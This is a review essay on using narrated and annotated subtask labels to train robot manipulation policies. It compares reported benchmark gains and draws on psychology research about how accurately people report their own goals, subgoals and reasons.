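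In *FineART*, the benefit of subtask labels depends on the task. Averaged over six tasks, policies succeeded 28.0% of the time when trained with labels and 26.0% without them. Labels raised success from 16% to 32% on the towel task but lowered it from 96% to 72% on the shelf task, and no policy completed the pegboard task. These policies used a technique that shields the pretrained vision and language network from changes caused by learning actions. Without that technique, the averages were 24.7% with labels and 17.3% without, so labels and shielding may provide some of the same benefit.

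*PDRVLA* reports how a policy fares when it writes its own subtask descriptions and then acts on them. On a benchmark of 10,030 simulated cases, this raised success only from 89.9% to 90.2%. On eight harder kitchen tasks, with 100 episodes each, the result depended on how often the policy updated the description:

| Subtask description | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (separately trained policy) | 26.3% |
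| Updated every 8 actions | 32.3% |
| Updated every 64 actions | 32.1% |
| Updated every 256 actions | 20.6% |

An out-of-date description was therefore worse than none. "Pick up the cup" may be correct when the policy generates it, but it becomes a bad instruction once the cup is in the gripper.

### Finer labels when someone else gives the steps

The largest reported gains come from tests in which a person or another program tells the robot what to do next. Choghari and colleagues' policy, trained with subtask labels, followed instructions about object locations 100% of the time, compared with 32% for a matched policy without subtask training. On a long task with step-by-step human guidance, the figures were 76% and 16%. These results show that subtask labels teach a robot to follow short instructions, but not that it can work out the steps itself. The 28.0% and 26.0% averages suggest a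 much smaller benefit when it has to do so.

In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison. They trained policies from the same starting network for the same number of steps and varied only the language. In the table below, "movements" are short segments such as lifting an object, and "varied wording" means the same segment may come with a terse command, a conversational one, or a description of the arm's motion or the object's destination.

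The researchers tested the policies on ten tasks from RoboCasa365, a kitchen simulator, with 240 episodes for each of two training runs. They also used seven tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a household benchmark so difficult that they measured the share of goal conditions met rather than complete successes. In the "written plan" columns, they wrote the steps and the simulator signaled when each was finished. In the "model's plan" columns, Claude Fable 5 wrote the steps from the opening images, and a smaller model used camera images to determine when to start the next step.

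| Language in training | Kitchen success, written plan | Kitchen success, model's plan | Household progress, written plan | Household progress, model's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only (no plan given) | 16.9% | 16.9% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Subtask only | 40.6% | 38.1% | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Task and subtask | 41.7% | 40.2% | 15.4% | 9.1% |
| Task with subtasks and movements | 45.6% | 44.0% | 14.3% | 8.4% |
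| Subtask, varied wording | 42.5% | 40.6% | 16.0% | 10.3% |
| Task with subtasks and movements, varied wording | 51.7% | 48.5% | 17.4% | 14.3% |

The experiment can't separate two causes of the increase from 16.9% to around 40%. The better policies had learned from subtask labels, and they also received each step at the right time during the test, while the policy in the first row had to decide when to start the next step.

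The other rows are easier to compare because all of those policies received a plan. The richest labels produced about 48 more kitchen successes in 480 episodes than task and subtask labels did. Chance variation between episodes can't explain a difference that large, although there were only two training runs. Adding movements without varied wording produced only about 19 more successes, which could be chance. On the household tasks, the results with these movement labels match those with subtask labels to three decimal places, in both training runs and with both kinds of plan. Separately trained policies are very unlikely to match that closely, so those figures deserve some caution.

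What a label describes also matters. In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, an earlier study with the same lead author, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model describe the same segments in four ways: the motion, the scene layout, the arm's pose, and the segment's purpose. No kind of description was best for every task, not even purpose, which is the closest to a subgoal. They then trained a small model to supply the most useful description for each task, or to add nothing if every kind did worse than the plain task label. This model raised average success on 17 kitchen tasks by five percentage points.

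### The scale of recent datasets

*AIRoA-0* (Wu, Ota and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 16,151 hours of demonstrations by people holding a gripper in each hand, with no robot present. The dataset has 10.65 million subtask segments, more than 250 times as many as the bag-packing data, and the average segment lasts about five and a half seconds. Each segment has an instruction for the whole task, such as "Replace the parts of the robot vacuum cleaner", and one for the current step, such as removing the first used mop pad.

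During main training, the robot's policy receives either the task instruction or the step instruction. When it receives the task instruction, it also has to predict the step, but that prediction doesn't influence its actions. Later, the researchers group consecutive subtasks into stages. Sorting parts into eight numbered cells, for instance, has three stages. The policy learns to predict the current stage and uses that prediction to guide its actions. The system averages recent predictions so that a single mistake doesn't switch the robot to another stage.

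On ten tasks, with 15 trials each and partial credit for unfinished work, this system averaged 78%, compared with 27% for the best of four other models trained on the same task demonstrations. How much the subtask labels contributed to this difference is unknown, because Wu and colleagues don't report a version without them, and their system also differs from the others in its earlier training data, its visual processing and the way it generates movements.

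*PDRVLA*'s labeled video dataset is even larger, at 1.79 billion frames. The model that wrote most of its labels processed about one frame per second, and software then copied each label to the frames in between. A boundary between subtasks can therefore easily be off by half a second, about as long as some grasps take.

*FineART* is smaller, with 1,718 hours and 533,913 subtask labels, but people wrote all the labels. The annotators had not steered the robots themselves, which Choghari and colleagues present as an advantage because it keeps out "labeling bias from the teleoperators". Damen and colleagues had a different aim and wanted people to describe their own kitchen videos. It is useful for training a robot if everyone describes the same movement in the same way, but using separate annotators removes the idiosyncrasies that show how a particular operator divided the task.

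### Helpful labels and faithful labels

Labels can improve a robot's control without matching the demonstrator's plan. For the kitchen data in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim and colleagues found the movement segments with a program that had no access to the video or to any verbal account. When the gripper is holding something, the program labels the segment a lift or a lower if at least half of the gripper's total motion is vertical, and a carry otherwise. Someone moving an apple into a bowl surely doesn't plan to stop lifting and start carrying at the moment the vertical share falls below half. Yet after training on these labels, the robot followed "move the arm down" in 78% of tests, up from 11%, and "move the arm back" in 44%, up from 3%.

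A label can also state the operator's purpose faithfully and still not teach a robot how to act on it in new situations. Suppose that in every recording of the bag-packing task, the sponge starts in front of the bag, and the operator truthfully says "clear the opening" before moving it to the left. The low-level policy learns to connect those words with lifting a sponge from that spot and putting it down on the left. It doesn't learn to leave the sponge alone when the sponge starts somewhere else and the opening is already clear, because every recording pairs the command with the same movement. A pretrained language model might supply some of the missing meaning, but the policy would still have to connect that meaning with a different action.

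## What people can report about their own steps, and what talking does to them

The operator in the last example says "clear the opening" and means it. Such words are evidence of the intended decomposition only if operators know their own subgoals and having to state them doesn't change them. Psychologists have argued about both conditions since the 1970s. They studied puzzles, shopping, surgery, driving and golf rather than robots, so applying their findings to narrated demonstrations takes some inference.

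### Causes that people don't notice

People can usually give a reason for what they did. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often arrive at this reason by working out what would plausibly cause such behavior, much as a stranger would, and then mistake the result for something they observed in themselves.

They rely partly on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Two cords hung from the ceiling of a cluttered laboratory, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other, and the task was to tie their ends together. One solution, which most people couldn't find, was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. They then typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When he asked how they got the idea, they said things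 like "It just dawned on me", and slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, even under persistent questioning. Some of them had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. These people all said the twirling had helped them and denied that the moving cord had.

In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby in a store which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

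Another of their experiments bears on who should label a demonstration. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counseling job. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, read a one-line description of each fact and estimated how it would influence them.

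For three of the ratings, the readers' reports had little to do with the real influences. The correlations were −0.31 for how much they liked the applicant, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she would be and 0.11 for how flexible. For intelligence, the correlation was 0.94, but the outsiders achieved 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

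That standard is useful for judging the claim by Damen and colleagues that people who narrate their own kitchen videos reveal their "true intention". A narrator who says "wash carrot" is right, but anyone else who watches the video could say the same. Showing that narrators have special knowledge would require cases like the sponge in front of the bag, where an outsider can see the movement and still get the purpose wrong.

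The evidence has limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. All the questions came after the fact, if only by seconds or minutes, so the experiments don't rule out that people could report such influences during the task.

A more important limit is that Nisbett and Wilson's experiments are about causes, such as a hint, a place on a table, or a spilled cup of coffee, whereas a subgoal is a purpose. The question "Why did you move the sponge?" can be about the operator's purpose, such as getting a clear opening, or about the cause of the movement, such as a habit of picking up the nearest object first. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more about their own plans than an observer does, and that people may know whether they were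 pursuing a particular intention. They warn, however, that a vivid thought can mislead a person about what drove the behavior.

This concession applies to narration only when the operator had a purpose in mind to report. An operator who moved the sponge out of habit and then has to explain it will probably do what the shoppers did and find a reason that sounds right.

### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on whether the person ever attended to the information. Their model uses the standard distinction between short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at a time, and long-term memory, which holds far more but stores and retrieves it more slowly. People can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. Some of it also reaches long-term memory and may be available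 later. Information they never attended to is in neither, so they can only infer it.

Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head may be able to report the intermediate result 315. But someone adding 3 and 4 can't say how the 7 came to mind, because only the answer reaches attention.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of report. At Level 1, people say aloud thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, they put into words something else they are attending to, such as an image. At Level 3, they have to do extra thinking to produce the report, for example by picking out one kind of information, describing movements they don't normally watch, or finding reasons. "Now the pen," said while reaching for it, is probably Level 1 or 2. "I'm moving the sponge because it blocks the opening" is Level 1 or 2 if the person was already thinking about the opening, and Level 3 if they had to come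 up with the reason.

On this account, Nisbett and Wilson's participants were inaccurate because they were asked about something they had never attended to. Ericsson and Simon also point to a less famous result of Maier's. Everyone who described reaching the pendulum solution in more than one step mentioned the moving cord, and only some of those who said the solution came all at once left it out. Ericsson and Simon suggest that in a sudden solution, the hint passes through short-term memory too briefly to be reported. This is a reasonable explanation for the omission, but it doesn't make the reports any safer to use, because people who had no memory of the real cause named a false one instead of saying they didn't know.

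The two papers therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and what they plan, and Ericsson and Simon accept that the reasons people give are often inferences. All four expect reports to get worse with delay. For narrated demonstrations, the open question is how much of a practiced manual task the demonstrator attends to at all.

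Ericsson and Simon also explain how the wording of a question affects the value of the answer. If an experimenter asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a person can say yes without remembering anything. It is better to ask which subgoals, if any, the person used, because the person then has to name them. A spontaneous remark such as "I was first trying to get X" is better still, because the experimenter has given no hint that subgoals are of interest. By this standard, asking an operator whether the sponge was in the way or offering a menu of possible purposes is a poor method.

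They similarly distinguish particular questions from general ones. Someone asked "What were you thinking just then?" has to recall a thought, while someone asked "How do you do this task?" may give a theory of how one ought to do it. The recipes that Perrett and colleagues collected, with each cook's own changes, probably contain both kinds of answer.

The model also gives a rough idea of what people can remember when they narrate later. Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing a new item in long-term memory takes eight to ten seconds. If each of the two-second actions in Perrett and colleagues' videos had to be stored separately, a cook could store only one in every four or five. But people can combine several actions into a single item, such as fetching a plate, so they may remember something closer to subgoals than to individual movements. A cook who narrates while watching the video sees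 every movement again, and can describe movements they don't remember making.

### Explaining a choice that one didn't make

People can also be mistaken about what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they secretly switched the photographs, handed people the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch and explained the choice. The researchers call this choice blindness, and Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

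The method has an advantage over the stockings study. A shopper who praises the knit of a pair of stockings might have been thinking about the knit, but someone who explains why they preferred a face they had turned down can't be remembering a reason for preferring it, because they never did. Yet according to the BPS Research Digest, the reasons people gave for switched choices and for real ones did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Fluency and specificity are therefore weak evidence that the reasons in a narration are genuine.

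The effect occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. Hall and colleagues (2010) switched samples after people had chosen between two tastes or smells. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even with flavors as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces but had an expert interviewer help people describe some of their choices. Participants who received this help detected 80% of the switches, whereas those in the original version missed 79.6% by the researchers' count. The researchers conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can gain access to the process through specific mental acts, such as those the interview prompts.

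The improvement is large, but people can detect a switch just by remembering which face they chose, so detection doesn't show that their account of how they chose it is accurate. Spending longer on a choice may also make it easier to remember, whatever the interviewer does. Still, the result suggests that poor reports partly reflect how little effort people put into remembering, so careful interviews could improve narrations. For a dataset with tens of thousands of segments, such interviews would be practical only for a small sample.

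Demonstrators probably remember their plans better than these participants remembered their choices. An operator who sets the sponge aside to pack it later has to remember that plan until the sponge is in the bag, whereas the participants had no need to remember which of two strangers looked nicer. Once the bag is packed, though, the operator no longer needs the plan, and someone who narrates days later may be in much the same position as the participants.

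People may also misreport a plan that changed partway through. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study in which researchers recorded high school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, a student working for the researchers argued the others out of their views in a group discussion. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions and reminded them that the answers would be checked. Students who had favored busing recalled having opposed it, on average, and nobody said that the discussion had changed their mind. The study didn't test plans, but if plans behave like opinions, an operator who first moved the sponge to clear the opening and then decided to pack it might sincerely report having planned to pack it all along, which is the same hindsight error an outside labeler can make.

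### What experts leave out

Most of these experiments involved unfamiliar situations. Robot operators and home cooks repeat the same actions hundreds of times, and practice changes what they can report. Ericsson and Simon compare practice to compiling a computer program. A practiced process runs faster, often about ten times as fast, because it no longer passes its intermediate results through short-term memory. People can then no longer report those results, so a novice may be able to describe steps that an expert can't.

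Surgeons can leave out much of a procedure when they teach it. Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared what the experts said with a reference list of 46 steps, drawn up with the help of three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions, 73% of the decisions and 71% of the clinical knowledge. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

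The same experts then took part in a cognitive task analysis, a structured interview in which a researcher asks repeatedly about actions, decisions and the signs that guide them. They described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with prompting. The experts therefore still had much of the missing knowledge but didn't think to mention it.

Yates, Feldon and Clark give a similar general figure in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*. They say experts describing a complex task omit about 70% of the decisions they make. They cite this figure in describing a course on cognitive task analysis, so it is best read as a rule of thumb.

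The surgeons' percentages also need some care, because they are based on only three experts and a list of five decisions. The list came from what surgeons said in interviews, so it can't include anything that none of them could put into words. It may also include steps that a particular surgeon doesn't take or, as with the unmentioned cupboard door, doesn't think of as separate.

It is more worrying when experts leave out a decision than when they leave out an action, because the action is still visible in the recording. A decision, such as checking whether the opening is blocked and moving the sponge only if it is, may not show up in the recording if the check always has the same result.

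Golf provides some evidence that experts can still report what they are trying to do. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, more-skilled and less-skilled golfers thought aloud while putting. Both groups reported more thoughts on difficult putts, such as long ones and those under stress from a new position. They didn't differ significantly in the number of thoughts about the mechanics of the stroke. *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* concludes that skilled players keep using thought to plan and analyze their shots, and that golfers acquire more refined plans as they become skilled.

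If the same is true of manual tasks, practiced operators would stop attending to the details of a grasp well before they stopped attending to its purpose. But the purpose may be more likely to drop out of attention in bag packing than in golf. Golfers have time to consider each putt, and each one is a little different, whereas an operator's fortieth bag is much like the thirty-ninth and may need no planning.

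### Thinking aloud and explaining

Reactivity is a change in how people perform a task because they have to talk about it. Under Ericsson and Simon's model, saying what one is already thinking should at most slow a person down, but having to explain should change the thinking.

They describe several experiments consistent with this. In one, 40 people thought aloud while learning which features distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked in silence. Both groups solved equally many problems, but the people who talked took about 50% longer. In another, people slid numbered tiles into a given arrangement. Those who worked in silence and those who thought aloud reached the same subgoals, such as completing the first row, but those who thought aloud made more moves in the first few puzzles. They also had to tell the experimenter which tile to move instead of pressing a key, so the extra moves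 may not have come from thinking aloud.

Giving reasons had a much larger effect on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. People who had to give a reason for every move while practicing on small stacks needed fewer moves than people who didn't, and later did far better on a larger stack. In a follow-up, people who gave their reasons silently used fewer moves, as did those who spoke, so the benefit came from having to find reasons rather than from speaking.

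For a dataset, that benefit also has a drawback. A demonstrator who has to explain each step may produce a cleaner demonstration, with a clear purpose behind every movement, and a robot may learn more from it. But the demonstrator may have formed those purposes because they were asked to explain the steps. This is another reason to be cautious about using the narrate-and-act takes of Grauman and colleagues to interpret the silent ones.

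Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, tested the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining with a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results. It covered 94 comparisons, with nearly 3,500 participants, between people who talked during a task and people who did it in silence. For thinking aloud, the correlation between talking and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups. Every kind of talking tended to make tasks take longer.

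An average effect of zero on accuracy doesn't rule out changes in the steps people take, since two people may solve a puzzle equally well by different routes. The sliding-tile experiment is more informative because it compared the subgoals people reached, but it is a single experiment with a confounding difference between the groups.

### When the task doesn't wait

Taking longer matters more on the road than in a puzzle, because a driver may notice a hazard too late. Some advanced driving courses teach drivers to give a running commentary on what they see and think, and this training can improve later performance. But in *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses*, Young, Chapman and Crundall (2014) found that people responded to hazards significantly more slowly while giving a commentary than untrained people who stayed silent. From this and a second experiment,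 which included a shorter, clipped style of commentary, the researchers concluded that commentary can slow responses. In a follow-up, Young, Crundall and Chapman (2017) found that live commentary impaired hazard perception even after practice.

Ericsson and Simon had used driving commentary as an example of Level 3, because drivers must keep checking whether what they see is the kind of thing they should report. The results fit that classification, but they don't separate the burden of this checking from the burden of talking itself.

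Talking usually interferes less with steering a robot arm, because the operator can stop the arm and speak. But some subtasks can't be paused, such as pouring a liquid or catching a rolling object. An operator who talks during these steps may react late, and the robot would learn the late reaction along with the rest of the movement. It makes sense to let operators stay silent during such steps and describe them immediately afterwards.

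### Describing a skill and then using it

Describing a movement after making it can worsen the next attempt. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, Flegal and Anderson (2008) had golfers of low and intermediate skill learn an unusual putt. Some then described in detail what they had done, while others did an unrelated verbal task. When they tried the putt again, the intermediate golfers who had described it did significantly worse than those who had done the other task.

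The University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills* describes a study of 80 golfers. Live Science's *Golf Tip* reports that they practiced a putt until they had sunk it three times in a row, and that those who then spent five minutes describing the putt needed about twice as many attempts to succeed again. It quotes Anderson as saying that the description reduced the skilled players to the level of novices. In the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?*, the researchers add that professionals with a lot of practice talking about their skill might be less affected.

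The result seems to conflict with Fox and colleagues' finding that describing and explaining usually help, but the tasks differ. Planning helps people solve the Tower of Hanoi, and explaining makes them plan. A putt depends on movements that are hard to put into words, so describing it may turn a golfer's attention to the wrong things. Ericsson (2002) argues that such harm comes from procedures that prescribe what people must describe, not from letting them express their thoughts freely. The golfers followed such a procedure, since they were told to describe their actions in detail. Short phrases such as "pick up the pen" require much less description, so they should do much less harm.

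### What to expect from narrated demonstrations

None of these experiments involved a person narrating a robot demonstration, so everything in this part is inference. The table shows the pattern the evidence suggests, depending on when the person speaks.

| Time of speaking | What the step is | Why the step is needed | Effect on the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the step | Reliable, since the plan has to be in mind | Reliable if the purpose was part of the plan; otherwise the person may invent one to have something to say | More planning, and pauses that may divide one step into two |
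| During the step | Reliable but incomplete, with silences when the task is hard | Often left out, or found by extra thinking | Slower movement, and late reactions if the task doesn't wait |
| Right after the step | Mostly reliable, but the outcome may color it | Fairly reliable if the person had thought of the purpose | None on that step; possibly a worse next attempt if the description is long |
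| Days later, from video | Reliable for what the video shows | Often no better than an observer's guess | None on the recording |

Some experimental evidence suggests that announcing a step in advance changes how people act. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which people who had to say what they were going to do before they touched a set of switches solved the problem in fewer attempts than people who didn't have to say anything. The people who spoke may have planned better, or they may just have tried out wrong moves in their heads. Shi and colleagues' operators were in a similar situation, so they may have made fewer exploratory movements than they would have in silence.

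During a step, people are likely to stop narrating where a learner most needs help. Ericsson and Simon report that people say less or stop talking under heavy mental load. Consistent with this, teachers in the Sawyer study went silent when they struggled to position the arm. When people speak while handling objects, they often say "Yep" or "Dammit", which evaluates an attempt without describing it. Such remarks can still show that a movement failed.

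If people who narrate videos of their own actions gradually forget their purposes and rely on general knowledge instead, their stated reasons should become more like those of outside observers as the delay grows. Researchers could test this by asking some demonstrators for reasons within seconds and others after a week, and having strangers guess the reasons from the same videos. If the reasons given after a week are no closer to the immediate ones than the strangers' guesses are, there is little point in asking demonstrators to narrate the videos instead of hired annotators.

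Narrations by novices and experts should have different flaws. A novice attends to small steps, such as opening the gripper or lining it up with the pen, and can report them. But these steps may reflect a struggle with the controls more than a plan for the task, and they will change as the person improves. An expert works in larger steps and is likely to leave out the movements within each step and the checks used to choose the next one. An expert's narration is therefore probably closer to a stable decomposition but less complete as a lesson. Asking the expert to fill in the missing details would improve the lesson, but the added steps would not be good evidence of how the expert divides the task.

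The same person can shift from deliberate to routine narration within a dataset. An operator packing bags may at first have to think about what to do next before announcing it. Hundreds of bags later, the operator may say "pick up the sponge" as routinely as they make the movement that follows. The words would be the same in both recordings, but in the later one they might show only which step usually comes next.

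"Why" questions are the riskiest in every case, but researchers can reduce the risk by asking about the subgoal directly, as in "What should be true when you finish this step?", instead of asking for a reason. An operator who was clearing the opening can answer that nothing should be in front of the bag, and one who was setting the sponge aside can answer that it should be within reach for later. Someone who had no subgoal in mind can still make one up, so researchers should offer "I wasn't thinking about it" as an answer. Without that option, the dataset will contain a purpose for every step, whether or not the demonstrator had one.

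## Tests that compare stated subgoals with behavior

Suppose an operator answers this question by saying that nothing should be in front of the bag when the step is over. Checking that answer requires evidence of the operator's plan besides the operator's words. Useful evidence includes behavior that would have been different under a different plan, such as a choice between two equally short routes, a hesitation, a glance or a repair. The path of the sponge doesn't help because it fits both purposes, and an annotator's label doesn't help because the annotator worked from the same video. Another option is to use a computer program as the demonstrator, since its plan is recorded.

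### Stated subgoals and the routes people took

Correa and colleagues, whose theory explains subgoals as a way to reduce the computation that planning requires, ran the largest test of this kind. Each participant learned to get around a network of eight places, shown as icons in random order around a circle, so distance on the screen did not indicate the number of steps between places. Participants could see only the connections from their current location, except after every four journeys, when the program showed them the whole network.

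Each participant made 60 journeys. Half were a single step long, and the program chose these to keep any one place from becoming much more familiar than the rest. The researchers then asked about subgoals indirectly, telling participants to plan ten journeys of at least three steps and, for each, to "Choose a location you would visit along the way." Next, they asked directly which location participants would set as a subgoal on the same journeys, and told them to click on the destination if they had none. Finally, they asked which place participants would pick for instant teleportation if they did the task again. Of the 952 people who finished, the researchers kept the 806 whose later routes were, on average, no more than 75% longer than necessary. These people worked on 30 different networks.

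The share of answers that named each place correlated at 0.98 between the direct and indirect questions. This shows that the wording made little difference, although people answered both questions in one session about the same ten journeys. The correlation does not show whether either set of answers matches what people were doing when they navigated.

The teleportation answers correlated at only 0.58 with the answers to the direct question. They are noisier because each person gave just one. The teleportation question also seems to be about something else, since a good place to teleport to saves many steps but needn't be a place anyone would plan to walk through.

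The more important comparison is between people's answers and their behavior. The researchers selected journeys that a person had both made and answered questions about, and kept those where the person took one of two or more shortest routes. They then checked whether that route passed through the place the person later named.

| | Named place was on the route taken | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
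| Direct question | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| Indirect question | 70.6% | 65.2% |

With this many people, the differences are very unlikely to be due to luck. The 2022 preprint concludes that the questions are "robust and a valid construct for studying hierarchical planning". The published version drops that phrase but still reports a strong connection between the answers and planning, while acknowledging that the results "depend heavily on the self-reported subgoals". A gain of about five percentage points over chance shows a connection, but "strong" seems too generous.

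### Why chance is so high

"Chance" here means keeping the person's answer and picking one of the shortest routes at random. In a network of eight places, the shortest routes between two points often overlap, and any place they share is on whichever route the person took.

Suppose there are two shortest routes from A to B, one through C and then D, the other through C and then E. People who name C as a subgoal will pass through it on either route, while those who name D or E will pass through the point they named half the time by chance. If 40% of people name C and the rest name D or E, 70% would match by chance (40% + 30%). For the total to reach 75%, the people who named D or E would have to match about 58% of the time.

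People probably name places like C often. A simple rule that favors places lying on many shortest routes fit people's answers better than any other theory Correa and colleagues tested. The direct question also let people click on the destination, which lies on every route, so any such answers included in the comparison would match automatically.

For the direct question, the answers could therefore have beaten chance by about 30 percentage points, and they beat it by a sixth of that. If some answers name a place the person really steered by, and so always match, while the rest match only as often as chance would predict, then about one in six answers to either question would name such a place.

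That figure could be too low. The researchers asked their questions minutes after the journeys, because asking during a journey might have led people to go through the place they had just named. People were also still learning the network while they navigated, so some plans may have changed before the questions. The comparison also leaves out every journey on which someone took a longer route than necessary, which was roughly a quarter of the longer journeys. Some of these could be the most revealing cases, because going out of one's way to pass the café is much better evidence of a plan than passing it on the shortest route.

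The figure could also be too high, because a person who happened to go through D may later name it from memory of the route without having planned to reach it.

A fairer baseline than a random route would be the stated subgoals of another participant who learned the same network. Nisbett and Wilson's standard was that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By that standard, a participant's stated subgoals should predict their own route better than the other participant's do. Between 21 and 30 people worked on each network, so the existing data could probably settle this. The other participant's subgoals might predict the route just as well, because the layout of a network suggests certain subgoals to anyone who learns it. *Learning to Decompose* (2025) describes human-like subgoal preferences in neural networks that learned to travel through such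 graphs.

Two other results link the answers to behavior without relying on overlapping routes. People who named a subgoal more often, instead of clicking on the destination, took shorter routes (a correlation of −0.29 with route length), though careful people may simply be more likely to do both. On journeys where people took a shortest route, they responded more slowly at the places they later named, as if they had stopped there to plan the next part. Correa and colleagues didn't design the experiment to measure response times and say the finding needs a proper test. The finding is still promising for robotics because a recording of a robot arm already contains the operator's hesitations.

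### Signs of a plan that nobody has to report

*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) reports four experiments that depend less and less on what people say. In the first, 40 people learned which of a town's ten locations were next to each other. Before making any deliveries, they chose where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. The town had two halves joined by a single link, and people picked the two locations at the ends of that link 4.4 times as often as the others, after an adjustment for chance. Nobody saw a map, so they must have worked out the town's structure only from learning which locations were adjacent.

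A good bus stop isn't necessarily a subgoal, though. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020) found in *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* that no subgoal reduced the computation needed for planning in this town under the search method they modeled. They suggest that people may choose a bus stop by a different process from the one they use to plan. The same doubt applies to the teleportation question.

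In the second experiment, ten people made deliveries in a town where one location connected the two halves. When Solway and colleagues asked them to list the locations on a route in any order, they tended to start with the connecting one. They also "overwhelmingly" chose it when asked for just one location on the route, according to *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020). Solway and colleagues take this as a sign that people think of the connecting location first and fill in the rest later. But it is also the safest answer, because every route between the halves goes through it.

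The third experiment measured how quickly people answered instead of asking them to name a subgoal. Twenty-one people saw a start, a destination and a third location, and said whether the third was on the shortest route. They answered faster when it was the connecting location, and how often they were asked about each location didn't explain this. Speed is harder to fake than a stated subgoal, but people could also answer quickly because they know the connecting location is always on the way, without using it as a subgoal when they plan.

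The fourth experiment uses the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and doesn't require asking participants any questions. Some starting positions have two equally short solutions, one that moves the largest disk once and one that moves it twice. A person who plans around the largest disk should prefer to move it once, while a person who only looks for the shortest solution has no reason to prefer either. Of the 35 participants, 17 mostly moved it once and seven mostly moved it twice.

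Researchers could use this preference to check narration. If some people say "get the big disk across" and others talk only about the small disks, the first group should choose the single move more often. A silent group would also have to solve the same puzzles, because giving reasons changes how people approach the Tower of Hanoi. Kitchen and packing tasks have fewer ready-made choices between equally good solutions, but researchers can create them. For example, they could leave two free spaces at the same distance from the sponge, only one of which is convenient for packing it later.

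### Marking events with and without describing them

Most labels come from viewers, and psychologists have studied how viewers divide a video into events. In the standard method, people watch someone do an everyday activity and press a button whenever one unit ends and another begins. They do this twice, once for the largest units that seem natural and once for the smallest.

Zacks, Tversky and Iyer (2001), in *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events*, had viewers press a button to mark units of activity, and had some of them also describe each unit as they marked it. In both groups, the small units tended to fit inside the large ones, and describing the units strengthened this nesting. Viewers tended to specify the object involved when describing large units and what the person did to it when describing small ones. Viewers who described the activity from memory reported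 fewer units, but of the same general kind.

Having to describe may therefore change where viewers put boundaries. If so, annotators who mark and describe at the same time will produce a neater hierarchy than annotators who only mark. However, a later experiment by Kurby and Zacks found that describing did not affect how people divided the videos, even though they had expected it to help older viewers. They report this earlier result in *Age Differences in the Perception of Goal Structure in Everyday Activity* (2019).

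Their 2019 analysis also compares the boundaries with goals. Thirty-two younger and 31 older adults watched a woman put up a tent, a man plant window boxes and a man do his laundry. After each button press, they said aloud what had just happened. The researchers divided the same videos into goals at two levels, using a system that brain injury researchers had developed to track patients' everyday actions. Pouring milk into a bowl of cereal is a higher-level goal, and the actions that achieve it, such as removing the cap and picking up the bottle, are at the lower level. Viewers' boundaries tended to coincide with changes in these goals. Viewers mentioned higher-level goals more often when describing large units, and lower-level goals more often when describing small ones. Both patterns were stronger in the younger adults.

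This is good evidence that ordinary viewers can see goal structure in a video, and that asking for large units is a sensible way to get labels that resemble subgoals. But the viewers had practiced with feedback that steered them toward a certain unit length, so the researchers partly determined the level of detail. More importantly, the goals came from the researchers' coding of the videos, and the woman with the tent may have had other steps in mind. Filming people who had privately written down their steps beforehand would show how often viewers recover the actor's own division rather than merely a plausible one, although writing a plan could make the actor follow it more closely.

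### Checking recollections against eye movements

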